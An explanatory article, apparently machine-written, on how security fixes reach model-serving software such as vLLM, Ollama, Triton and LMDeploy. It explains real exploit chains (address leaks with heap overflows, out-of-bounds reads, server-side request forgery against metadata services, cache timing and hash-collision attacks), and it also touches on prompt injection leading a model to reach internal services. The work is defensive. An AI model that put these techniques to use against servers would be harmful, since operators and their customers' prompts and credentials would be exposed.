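# Fixing vulnerabilities in model-serving APIs: staging tests, staged release and rollback

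## What a model-serving API is and how a fix reaches it

A model-serving API (application programming interface) is the software that takes a prompt over the network, runs a model on it and returns the output. Chatbots, coding assistants and company search tools send their text to such a service, which runs a large language model on accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. Like any program that accepts input from strangers, this software has flaws, and operators have to repair them while people are using the service. An untested repair can break the service, but the flaw stays open while the repair is being tested.

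The serving layer is all the software between the network and the model's arithmetic. Its central component is the inference engine, which loads a model onto accelerators and runs requests through it. vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are widely used open-source engines.

### One request, from the network to the model and back

Suppose a customer's program sends a question and a link to a photograph. The request first reaches a gateway, which checks the customer's API key (the secret string that identifies an account), limits how many requests each account may send, and keeps a log. Many operators use a general-purpose reverse proxy such as nginx or Envoy as the gateway. *Security*, a guide for people who deploy the vLLM engine, recommends a reverse proxy because the engine's own key check covers only some of its addresses. The unprotected addresses include one that pauses generation for everybody.

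The API server sits behind the gateway. It turns the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes, and fetches the photograph and decodes it into pixels. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, this server runs as a separate process and uses eight threads to load media by default. It also handles any system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's words) that the application adds.

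The engine core then schedules the request. In vLLM, a scheduler keeps one queue of waiting requests and another of running ones. Before each pass through the model, it selects a batch of requests, either in order of arrival or by priority. Worker processes, one per GPU, run the whole batch through the model together. In the simplest case, each pass generates one token for every request in the batch, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes.

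The engine stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every pass. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" in the model's attention calculations. The engine may keep these results after the request ends and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same words. Finally, the serving software turns the new tokens back into text and streams it to the customer. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same sequence for five engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM.

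In a large company, a request passes through many machines. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's own engine. A frontend tokenises the prompt and sends its length and cache keys to a coordinating program, which picks a worker based on load and how much of the prompt the worker can reuse from cache. The frontend then sends the tokens directly to that worker. The KV cache extends from GPU memory to ordinary memory, a remote cache and a distributed file system, so data computed from a prompt can end up on a different machine from the GPU that computed it.

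### What the machines hold, and why customers share them

Each of these parts keeps something in memory that a stranger should not read.

| Part | In its memory while it runs |
|---|---|
| Gateway | Customers' API keys; prompts and answers in transit |
| API server | Prompts and system prompts as plain text; decoded images and audio; the operator's own credentials |
| Engine core | Tokens of waiting and running requests; the map of the KV cache |
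| GPU workers | The model's weights; the KV cache itself; in some set-ups, copies of the operator's credentials |

An engine may also need credentials, which are easy to overlook, such as a token to download a restricted model from Hugging Face, the main public store of models, or a key to the operator's cloud storage. When vLLM spreads a model over several machines with Ray, a framework for distributed computing, it can copy nearly every environment variable from the main process to the workers. The vLLM project warns that operators must list as an exception any secret they want to keep from the workers.

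Customers share machines mainly because the weights are so large. In one example from vLLM's documentation, a model with 405 billion parameters has roughly 810 gigabytes of weights and runs on 16 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. Hardly anyone would set aside such a cluster for a customer who sends a question every few minutes. Batching and caching add to the saving. The GPUs have to read the weights from memory at every pass, and one read can serve a whole batch. Guo and colleagues measured cache hit rates of up to 80–90% in three production applications at Alibaba, and by September 2026 the engine was serving 6,337 of the company's business units.

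Sharing puts prompts from unrelated users in the same process at the same time, so a flaw that lets an attacker run commands in that process puts all of them at risk. The cache can also leak information about other users' prompts, because a prompt whose opening is already cached gets its first token sooner. vLLM lets operators keep customers' cached text separate with a cache salt, a secret value included in the cache's lookup key. Requests carry no salt by default, though, and adding one gives up some of the efficiency of sharing because less cached text can be reused.

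### The path of a fix

The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly known flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The program gives each one a CVE number, a public identifier, so that researchers, distributors and patching teams know they are discussing the same flaw. For instance, CVE-2026-22778 is a flaw in how vLLM handles images and video, and its records show nearly every stage of a repair.

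A fix usually begins with a private report. Under the procedure in vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, researchers submit reports through GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and a small team judges whether each report is right and how serious the flaw is. Severity is commonly scored from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score combines how easily an attacker can reach a flaw with how much damage follows. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists the factors for the vLLM case: an attack over the network, of low complexity, with no account or user action required, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Together these give a score of 9.8. Scores can differ between vendors because the same component may come in another version or from another build chain. The base score also does not reflect whether a particular operator's server accepts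 images.

Next the developers write a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. For flaws they rate critical or high, generally those with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more, vLLM's *Security Policy* prescribes writing the patch in a private copy of the code, so that outsiders cannot work out the flaw from the patch before the release. Patches for less severe flaws go through public pull requests, the usual way to propose a change, because the developers expect visibility to speed up review and adoption.

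Some organisations hear of a flaw early, typically a few days before the release. Sidhpurwala (2025) announced this arrangement in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, at first only for distributors of open-source operating systems. Other organisations that ship or use vLLM can now take part if they meet at least one condition, such as having a substantial deployment of their own.

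The project then publishes a release, a numbered version that contains the patch, together with an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability and the versions it affects. Attackers can read the advisory as soon as operators can. For the image flaw, the CVE Program's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1.

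Many operators never install the project's own release and instead rely on a distributor, a company that packages open-source software and supports it for paying customers. Red Hat ships vLLM in container images, which are sealed bundles of a program and the libraries it needs, with separate images for different kinds of accelerator. So Red Hat issued eight advisories, for different products and versions, for a single fix from the original project. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:3461* (2026) delivered the fix for Nvidia GPUs in the 3.2 line on 27 February, and its *RHSA 2026:30089* (2026) did the same in the 3.3 line on 25 June. Chainguard, another distributor, had published its own notice, *CGA-86m7-jvmf-2w7h* (2026), by 6 February.

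These builds contain much more than the one patch. Red Hat's February advisory lists 40 CVE numbers. Red Hat's *Version 3.4.1 release notes* describe fixes for six vulnerabilities in bundled libraries, while vLLM stays at version 0.18.0. A single product version can also include several engine versions. According to Red Hat's *Version 3.4.0 release notes*, the main build contained vLLM 0.18.0, the preview image for Google's TPU chips contained 0.13.0, and the one for Intel's Gaudi chips contained 0.17.1. The engine's version number alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a fix is present, and an operator has to check the distributor's statement for the exact image.

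The new image is now in a registry, an online repository from which operators download it. A well-equipped operator has a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and releases each change. The pipeline fetches the image, adds the operator's settings and tests the result on staging, a copy of the production service with no real users. The operator then does a canary release, sending a small share of real traffic to the new version and comparing it with the old one. If something goes wrong, the operator can return the service to its previous version (a rollback), but rolling back a security patch also restores the vulnerability.

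Alibaba follows roughly this process. A new version must first pass regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. It then enters a limited rollout, where Guo and colleagues compare its error rates, abnormal outputs, latency and resource use with those of the version already in service. If the new version performs worse, the rollout is paused and the service can be returned to the earlier version.

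At this point the patch protects only users whose requests go to the canary. A replica, which is one running copy of the serving software with its model loaded, reads its code when it starts and keeps running that code even if the registry holds a newer image. The operator has to stop the replica, start it from the new image and wait while it loads the weights again. This can mean replacing many processes, since one vLLM configuration on eight GPUs has 17. Until every replica has restarted, an attacker can still reach the flawed code by sending more requests. If nine replicas out of ten have restarted and the gateway spreads traffic evenly, one request in ten still goes to therest.

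### Who has to act

How many organisations stand between the patch and the restarted replica depends on who runs the service.

A company that serves its own model on its own engine, as Alibaba does, controls every step of a fix. Its engineers can begin as soon as they learn of a flaw, without waiting for anyone else's build. But they have no upstream project to do the work for them, so they must find or receive the report, write the patch, test it and restart the replicas themselves. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a company with its own engine must validate and maintain it for as long as it is in use. They also explain that running a heavily modified copy of someone else's engine is not an easy alternative, because the company must repeatedly reconcile its changes with the original and risks a regression each time. A security patch from upstream would have to go through the same process.

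When an enterprise runs a distributor's build, such as Red Hat's, the distributor must produce the fixed image before the enterprise can install it and restart. While it waits, the enterprise can look for a workaround, a change that blocks or limits use of the flaw without removing it from the code, but there may be no practical one. For the image flaw, Red Hat offered no mitigation that met its own criteria for ease of use, breadth of application and stability. In return for this dependence, the enterprise has the distributor maintain the dozens of libraries in the bundle.

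A team that runs the open-source engine itself can get the upstream release as soon as it is published, but must do the remaining work itself: noticing the advisory, moving to the fixed version, testing it with its own models and hardware, and restarting. It must also watch the libraries the engine depends on, since the danger in the image flaw came partly from a separate bug in a media decoder that vLLM calls. Unless the team qualifies for advance notice, it learns of a critical flaw when everyone else does. A small team with no one assigned to read advisories may not learn of it at all, which in practice makes this the least certain of the three arrangements for getting a fix.

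Customers of a hosted API send requests to a service that another company runs, so they are not operators in any of these senses. They cannot install a patch or see whether the company has installed it. vLLM has an address that returns its version number without requiring a key, but a gateway that follows vLLM's advice to expose only the addresses users need would block that address.

Cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they had found and fixed in their services unless customers had to do something, according to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024). In June 2024 Microsoft said it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act, and SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports the same decision at Google Cloud. The tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on these records means that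 customers have nothing to install. The CVE rule that Microsoft cites recommends but does not require disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the provider needs to act. Customers must still take the provider's word that a flaw is fixed, because they cannot use the record to check that every replica has restarted or that the provider has not since rolled the patch back.

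## Which flaws count as serving-layer vulnerabilities

A serving-layer vulnerability is a defect in the serving software that lets someone read, change or stop something they should not, regardless of the model's output. What people should not do depends on the operator's security policy, which may be unwritten. The CVE Program's definition covers violations of implicit policies as well as explicit ones, and any shared service has an implicit policy that customers can't read each other's prompts.

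The last part of the definition suggests a test, which is whether the attack would still work if the operator replaced the model with one that no wording could trick. If it would, the flaw is in the software around the model; otherwise, a patch to the inference engine would not have helped.

### Problems that need a different remedy

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. It fails the test for a serving-layer vulnerability because the gateway, API server and engine have all worked correctly. NVIDIA argues that a model's statistical behaviours, such as bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to adversarial inputs, do not meet the CVE definition, and that application designers have to deal with them. The CVE rules are less categorical. They forbid deciding whether a flaw gets a CVE number solely because the technology is AI.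 But they also advise against counting ways around "inherently imperfect detection" as vulnerabilities, and that seems to include ways around a filter for harmful prompts.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software defect, links prompt injection to applications that fail to neutralise untrusted text when they build a prompt. An AI working group that has drafted a playbook on when such problems should get CVE numbers told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. So prompt injection can be a vulnerability, but the fix usually belongs in the application.

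An attack can also involve both kinds of problem. vLLM has an optional tool that runs Python code written by the model in a container, which by default has access to the operator's network. An injected instruction could make the model write code that contacts internal services. A model that resisted injection would stop this particular attack, but the operator should still restrict the container's network access.

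Under the CVE rules, an open port should normally count as a vulnerability in the product if it is an insecure default, but not if an authorised user opened it through a well-documented setting. The default can be hard to establish, and sources disagree about it for Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine by default, and the exposure comes from a documented setting that many operators change. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security company whose researchers found the flaw, describes Ollama as listening on all network interfaces by default, with about 300,000 servers exposed to the internet. In either case, operators need to both close the port and install the patch, because anyone inside the network can still exploit an unpatched server, and strangers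 can still use a patched one if its port is open.

An ordinary reliability bug makes a service fail without giving anyone an advantage, as when an engine crashes now and then under normal load. The same faulty line of code is a vulnerability if one customer can use it to crash the engine at will for everybody else.

### Running code on the server

An attacker who can run commands in the serving process can reach nearly everything it holds. CVE-2026-22778, the image flaw in vLLM, let attackers run such commands by combining two defects.

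The first was an error message containing a memory address. The Python library that reads images raised the error when vLLM received an invalid image, and vLLM returned it to the client. Operating systems use address space layout randomisation (ASLR) to place a program's data at random memory addresses, so that an attacker who manages to corrupt memory does not know which address to target. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the leaked address reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8.

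The second defect was a heap overflow in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also occur inside videos. The decoder could write past the end of the memory reserved for the data and overwrite whatever came next. Red Hat traces this to a separate vulnerability, CVE-2025-9951. An attacker would send a link to a malicious video, which the server would fetch and decode automatically. Knowing the address, the attacker could overwrite the structures that control what the program does next and run their own commands.

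GitLab's advisory database adds that a default vLLM installation requires no key. Setting one does not stop the attack, because one of the server's endpoints processes the input before checking for a key. Servers that do not run a video model are unaffected. Version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw by cleaning the error messages, although OSV's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a response path that the fix missed. A leak's importance depends heavily on what an attacker can combine it with, and that entry scores the remaining address leak at 5.3, compared with 9.8 for the full chain.

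A 2025 case in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs models from many frameworks, also began with an error message. Triton's component for Python models has two processes that exchange data through a named region of shared memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an oversized request produced an error that included the region's full name. Triton also let clients name a shared memory region of their own, to avoid sending large inputs over the network, but it did not check whether the named region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore supply the leaked name and read or write the server's private memory.

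Wiz, a security company, outlined ways to get from there to full control of the server but withheld the details. NVIDIA released the fix in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025, less than twelve weeks after Wiz reported the problem. The same update repaired 14 other vulnerabilities (Jackson, 2025, *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*).

In both cases, fixing either defect would have broken the chain. Both defects are still worth fixing, because an overflow that seems impractical to exploit today becomes practical when someone finds another leaked address, and leaked addresses in error messages are easy to overlook.

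### Reading other people's data from memory

The Ollama flaw, CVE-2026-7482, lets an attacker read the server's memory without running any code on it. Users can upload a model as a GGUF file, a standard format for weights, and have Ollama quantise it (store each weight with fewer bits). The file records where each tensor (an array of weights) begins and how large it is. Versions before 0.17.1 used these figures without checking them against the file's actual length.

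If the file declares a tensor far larger than the data it contains, Ollama reads past the end of the data into whatever comes next in memory, which is called an out-of-bounds read. It then writes those bytes into the new model file as weights. Those bytes may include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The attacker can then use Ollama's upload function to send the file to a server they control. Neither creating the model nor uploading it requires a login.

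The attack works without the model answering a prompt, so the model's behaviour is irrelevant. The flaw's record lists a score of 9.1, slightly below the vLLM chain, because the attacker can't alter anything directly. But a stolen key may well give them access to another system where they can make changes.

The fix came out in February 2026, more than two months before the CVE record. It checks each tensor's declared position and size against the length of the file, and adds a length check just before the conversion. For operators who cannot upgrade yet, the CVE Program lists three workarounds: accepting only trusted connections, requiring a login for the two functions, and restricting outgoing traffic. Restricting outgoing traffic leaves the faulty read in place but makes it harder to get the stolen data out. Neither the patch nor the workarounds invalidate stolen keys, so Cyera advises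 anyone whose server was reachable from the internet to replace their keys.

### Confirming a guess by timing

CVE-2025-46570 gives an attacker much less, only a likely yes or no to a guess about someone else's prompt. vLLM stores its KV cache in chunks of several tokens, and it returns the first token faster when the opening of a prompt is already cached. An attacker who shares the server can therefore send a guess and measure the delay. The attack is most useful when the attacker already knows most of the text. For instance, if a law firm starts every request with the same form and only the client's name is unknown, the attacker can try one name after another.

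OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* describes a test with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a single GPU. The testers measured how well response times separated cached from uncached prompts, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cached prompt looks faster than a randomly chosen uncached one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.571 with one matching token and 0.99 with eight.

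The 0.571 result is barely above chance, though the testers considered it enough for an attacker to "reasonably distinguish" the two. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first try puts the guess into the cache. The result for eight tokens is far more worrying, but the testers had set the chunk size to only two tokens. With larger chunks, a guess has to be right for more tokens before anything speeds up. How clear the signal is also depends on the hardware, the size of the model, the load and the length of the prompt.

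Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46570* gives the flaw a score of 2.6, because the attack is complex, requires an account and reveals little. That score seems reasonable for a server used by one company, but less so when competitors share a server and their system prompts are valuable.

OSV lists 0.9.0 as the first fixed version, but upgrading alone does not close the channel because the cache salt is still optional. For shared servers, vLLM's guide recommends adding a salt to every request and using a different one for each customer or group that should be kept apart. The salt has to be long and random, since an attacker could guess one based on a user name or account number.

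### Making the server fetch internal addresses

When a request includes a link to a photograph, the server downloads whatever the link points to. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker uses such a link to make the server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector class* (2025) describes this flaw in vLLM, CVE-2025-6242, which has a severity score of 7.1. Affected versions did not adequately restrict which hosts a link could point to.

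If the link contains an internal address, the request comes from inside the operator's network, behind the firewall. Services there often require no password because outsiders can't normally reach them. An attacker can learn whether anything is running at that address from the delay or the error message, even if the reply isn't an image. In a cluster managed by llm-d, software that coordinates many vLLM servers, an attacker could also cause false reports about how full the KV cache is, and the cluster might then add or remove servers unnecessarily.

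On rented cloud machines, the most valuable target is usually the metadata service, an internal address where a machine can get temporary credentials. The security company Sysdig ran a decoy server with a similar flaw in LMDeploy, another inference engine, and recorded an attack less than 13 hours after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the attacker spent eight minutes using the image loader to try the metadata service, a Redis data store, a MySQL database and other internal addresses. The decoy doesn't show how much the attacker would have obtained from a real company, but Sysdig points out that GPU machines often have broad permissions, including access to stored models and training data.

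The attacker switched between two vision models during the session, which Sysdig interprets as a precaution in case one refused suspicious inputs. Switching models does not affect the fetch, because the server downloads the file before passing it to the model.

vLLM's fix in 0.11.0 is an option that limits downloads to a list of approved domains. An operator who upgrades but never fills in the list remains exposed. The restriction also had a hole of its own. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24779*, vLLM used two different libraries to interpret links, and they disagreed about backslashes. One library could therefore approve a link to a permitted host while the other led the download somewhere else. Version 0.14.1 repaired this. vLLM also recommends turning off redirects, since otherwise an approved site could forward the server to an internal address.

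Operators can also block the traffic at the network level, and Sysdig recommends letting inference servers contact only model storage and logging services. OSV is more sceptical about leaving the problem to cluster-management software, which can't easily tell the engine's own internal requests from those caused by a customer's link. A network rule is probably most effective where the engine needs few internal connections. In a large cluster the engine needs many, so the check on the link itself matters more.

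### Giving one customer another's data

Isolation failures happen when software that serves several customers loses track of whose data is whose. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, express the rule for caches formally. A cache computes a key for each item by

*k* = *H*(*S*(*d*, *m*), *id*)

where *d* is the input, *m* is its metadata (an image's dimensions, for example), *S* converts both into a sequence of bytes, *id* identifies the customer or group, and *H* is a hash function, which reduces all of this to a short fingerprint. Isolation requires that two different values of *id* never give the same key. In vLLM, the cache salt does the job of *id*.

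vLLM's handling of images shows what can go wrong. To avoid computing a fingerprint for a large file each time, a client may attach its own identifier to an image. If two customers use the same identifier for different images, vLLM processes whichever arrived first and uses the result for both. The second customer gets an answer about the wrong picture. Someone who deliberately reuses another customer's identifier can also get output derived from that customer's image. vLLM makes clients responsible for choosing identifiers that others cannot guess, which leaves one customer's privacy dependent on another program's random numbers.

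The best-known isolation failure in an AI service happened at OpenAI in March 2023 and did not require an attacker. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the mechanism. ChatGPT's servers cached user information in Redis and reached it through a pool of shared connections. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for responses. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection could then receive the leftover response, even if the two requests came from different users.

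Usually the leftover data had the wrong type, and the user just saw an error. Occasionally the type matched, so the server accepted another person's data as valid. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library, but a change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March caused a spike in cancelled requests and made the mix-ups more frequent.

Some users saw titles from another active user's chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment-related information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window: names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. Some subscription emails went to the wrong people. Full card numbers were never visible, and OpenAI believed that extremely few users' data was actually seen by someone else.

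OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent the library's maintainers a patch and restored the service, losing a few hours of chat history. It notified affected users, searched its logs for misdirected messages and improved its logging. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who asked for it, which can catch a mix-up whatever caused it.

### Stopping the service

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a flaw that lets one client cause a denial of service, making a vLLM server unavailable to all its users. It involves speculative decoding, in which a quick method proposes several tokens at once and the main model accepts or rejects them. A certain pattern of requests could make the accepting step produce a token number outside the model's vocabulary, which crashed the worker process and made the service unavailable until the worker restarted. The flaw's severity score is 7.5,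 entirely because of lost availability. vLLM's policy generally puts denial of service in its moderate category, for scores from 4.0 to 6.9, so an operator who patches by category could treat the same crash as more or less urgent depending on whose scale they use.

Sending a huge number of requests can also bring a service down, but the CVE rules do not normally count this as a vulnerability, though they allow a CVE number when a product lacks common defences. The clearest candidates are requests that take the attacker very little effort but use a lot of the server's resources. For example, a client may send vLLM precomputed numerical data in a compressed form, and a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now checks the declared size before reserving memory, with a default limit of 2 gigabytes. A client can also ask for many answers to a single prompt. The default maximum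 is 16,384, and vLLM suggests around 64 or 128 for public servers.

### Two borderline cases

A cache bug that corrupts another user's answer counts as a vulnerability even if it reveals none of their text, because the definition covers changing data as well as reading it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on vLLM, which at the time looked up cached text with Python's built-in hash function. That function is fast, but it wasn't designed to withstand a deliberate search for two inputs with the same hash. After searching for about 30 minutes on two processor cores, the researchers found malicious text with the same hash as a legitimate prompt. vLLM then used the stored results for the malicious text in place of the real ones, with a 100% success rate.

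The attacker never sees the victim's question or the answer. A better model would not help, because it would still process the wrong text and have no way to detect the error. A chance match between two prompts' fingerprints would have been a reliability bug, but this was a vulnerability because someone could cause the match deliberately for much less than a dollar.

The severity of this attack is debatable. vLLM's policy gives hash collisions as an example of low-severity issues with negligible impact. That rating seems too low for an attack that can alter the answers of everyone who shares a cache, though the attacker presumably needs to know the text whose hash they want to match. The affected projects evidently took the attack seriously. All six that Wu and colleagues contacted, including Alibaba's RTP-LLM, acknowledged the vulnerabilities, and vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix adopted fixes.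 The remedies include a hash function designed to resist deliberate collisions and a random value that attackers can't predict.

The other borderline case is a flaw that an attacker can reach only in a rarely used mode. The speculative decoding crash, for example, requires vLLM's gRPC interface, an alternative way for programs to connect that is off by default. vLLM describes this interface as insecure and warns operators never to expose it to untrusted clients, so one could argue that anyone attacked through it has misconfigured their server.

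But the worker could crash even with the port closed to outsiders, because a trusted program inside the network could pass on a request from an untrusted customer that contained the wrong pattern. The mode is also a documented part of the product. The flaw therefore counts, and it received a CVE number. Under vLLM's severity policy, code execution in advanced set-ups such as multi-machine deployments also counts, though it is generally rated high instead of critical.

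The CVE Program advises against assigning a CVE number to a flaw that untrusted input can reach only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. For example, a crash that occurs only after someone edits the source code would not qualify.

Whether a flaw counts therefore depends on the product, even though the danger to a particular service depends on the operator's settings. An operator who runs only text models can reasonably patch CVE-2026-22778 less urgently but needs to keep a record of it, because adding a video model later would expose the server without any change to the engine's code.

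## The exposure window and the argument against delay

The exposure window is the time during which an attacker could exploit a flaw in a running service. It opens when the operator first deploys a version that contains the flaw. It closes when the last replica restarts with the fix, or earlier if a workaround blocks every route to the flaw. Much of the window usually passes before anyone knows about the flaw. The Ollama memory flaw, for example, affects every version before 0.17.1.

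### Five dates and three delays

Suppose that developers introduce a flaw at time *t*₀ and that a researcher finds and reports it at *t*₁. The developers release a fixed version at *t*₂, and a public notice of the vulnerability follows at *t*₃. The operator restarts the last replica at *t*₄. The time from the report to the end of the window is then

*t*₄ − *t*₁ = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂) + (*t*₄ − *t*₃)

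where *t*₂ − *t*₁ is the maintainer's delay, *t*₃ − *t*₂ is the announcement delay and *t*₄ − *t*₃ is the operator's delay. The announcement delay is negative if the notice comes out before there is a fix. The operator's delay is negative if the operator happens to install the new version before anyone describes it as a security fix.

Operators do not control all of their own delay. For example, users of Red Hat's builds had to wait until February or June, depending on the product line, for a fix to vLLM's image flaw.

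The sum counts every day equally, but some days are more dangerous than others. Before *t*₁, only an attacker who has found the flaw independently can exploit it. From *t*₂, anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. From *t*₃, reading the notice may be enough.

### Ollama: a fix without a notice

Cyera reported the Ollama flaw on 2 February 2026 and sent a reminder on 13 February. On 25 February Ollama acknowledged the flaw and shared a proposed fix, and Cyera confirmed the same day that it worked. Twenty-three days from report to working fix is a respectable time, and NVIDIA needed nearly twelve weeks for the Triton flaws.

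The announcement took much longer. Ollama asked Cyera to get a CVE number itself. The next day Cyera suggested GitHub's advisory system as a faster route, and warned that users wouldn't know the update was urgent unless Ollama labelled it as a security fix. On 2 March Cyera applied to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program. It asked again on 26 March, and after another month without a result it turned to Echo, a company that can also assign CVE numbers. Echo assigned one two days later, on 28 April.

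The announcement delay lasted between 57 and 68 days, depending on which dates are right. Cyera says the CVE record appeared on 1 May, but the CVE Program gives 4 May as the publication date. Cyera's timeline also contains an impossible date, listing a follow-up message on 29 February 2026. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* reports that version 0.17.1 shipped on 25 February and that its release notes did not mention security, whereas Cyera's entry for that day mentions only a proposed fix. PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.17.5 Adds Qwen 3.5 Models* (2026) covered a later version on 5 March, so 0.17.1 must have come out by then, probably in February.

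For those two months the fix was in Ollama's public source code, under a title about ensuring that a tensor's size is valid. A skilled reader could have guessed that it fixed a vulnerability. Most operators had no such clue, because vulnerability scanners look for CVE numbers and this flaw didn't have one. A new version wouldn't have stood out either, because Ollama releases so often that it had reached version 0.40.17 by 21 November, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026).

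Cyera's early-May count of about 300,000 reachable Ollama servers includes every version, so some of those servers must have been safe already. Anyone who upgraded on 5 March to try the new Qwen 3.5 models also got the security fix by luck, which made their operator's delay about minus two months.

### LMDeploy: attacked overnight

The LMDeploy flaw, which let attackers make the server fetch internal addresses, had the opposite problem, because the notice was detailed and attackers read it quickly. The project put an advisory on its own GitHub page on 18 April 2026 at 15:09 UTC. GitHub added it to its main advisory database on 21 April at 15:04, and the first attack reached Sysdig's decoy server 12 hours and 31 minutes later, on 22 April at 03:35. For an operator in Berlin, the database entry appeared at about five in the afternoon and the attack came before six the next morning.

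The figure depends on the starting point. Sysdig counts from the advisory's appearance in the main database because advisories on individual projects' pages can't easily be searched. An attacker watching LMDeploy's own page would have had about three and a half days. On the other hand, Sysdig set up the decoy only after the advisory appeared, so it couldn't have recorded anyone who attacked before then. The measurement is therefore good evidence that an operator can't count on having a full day, but a single observation is weak evidence of the typical delay.

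### llama.cpp: two days' head start

In November 2026 the developers of llama.cpp fixed CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in an optional component that spreads a model's work over several machines. An attacker who could reach this component could crash the server or run code on it. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fixed build, b12658, came out on 24 November and that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, published the details on 26 November.

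Announcing a flaw two days after releasing the fix seems close to ideal. Operators who update promptly are protected before attackers get a description of the flaw, and everyone else soon learns that the update matters. But few operators can review every build of llama.cpp. The build number rose by 54 in the three days after b12604, which fixed another flaw, came out on 21 November. The delay therefore mainly helps operators who update automatically, and they risk installing a faulty build.

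Faisal found no reports of exploitation as of 27 November, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no public exploit. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the advisory was just a day old.

### The argument for patching at once

The case against delay has four premises:

1. Attackers can learn how a flaw works from the published fix or advisory.
2. They act on it within hours or days.
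3. They can reach servers that still have the flaw.
4. Those servers hold prompts and credentials worth stealing.

If all four are true, each day that an operator waits after publication adds to the risk of a loss.

The LMDeploy attack is strong evidence that attackers can develop an exploit from a security advisory alone. Sysdig found no exploit code on GitHub or in any major exploit collection when the attack came. The advisory gave the attacker all the information needed by naming the affected file and parameter and explaining which check was missing.

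A second case the same week involved LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many companies put between their applications and model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, describes an attack on a flaw that let strangers query the gateway's database without logging in. The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold secrets. When one table name didn't work, they tried again with the exact capitalisation LiteLLM uses. Clark infers that the attacker had either read LiteLLM's public database layout or had help from a language model.

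Language models could make this step much faster. Sysdig argues that an advisory as specific as LMDeploy's is practically a ready-made prompt for writing an exploit. This is plausible because the missing check was simple, but neither Sysdig nor Clark shows that these attackers used a model. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three AI services and found attack code with tidy imports, timeouts and explanatory comments, which people often associate with AI-written code, but it draws no conclusion about who or what wrote the code.

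The broader evidence on AI's role in exploitation is mixed. Verizon claims in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces its yearly study of data breaches, that attackers' use of AI has cut the time for defence "from months to mere hours". Yet according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), the study's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to organisations falling behind on patches than to AI. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, likewise declines in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) to call 2025 the year when breaches were a direct result of AI. Both studies cover 2025, before the latest models, so they probably understate what attackers can do with AI now.

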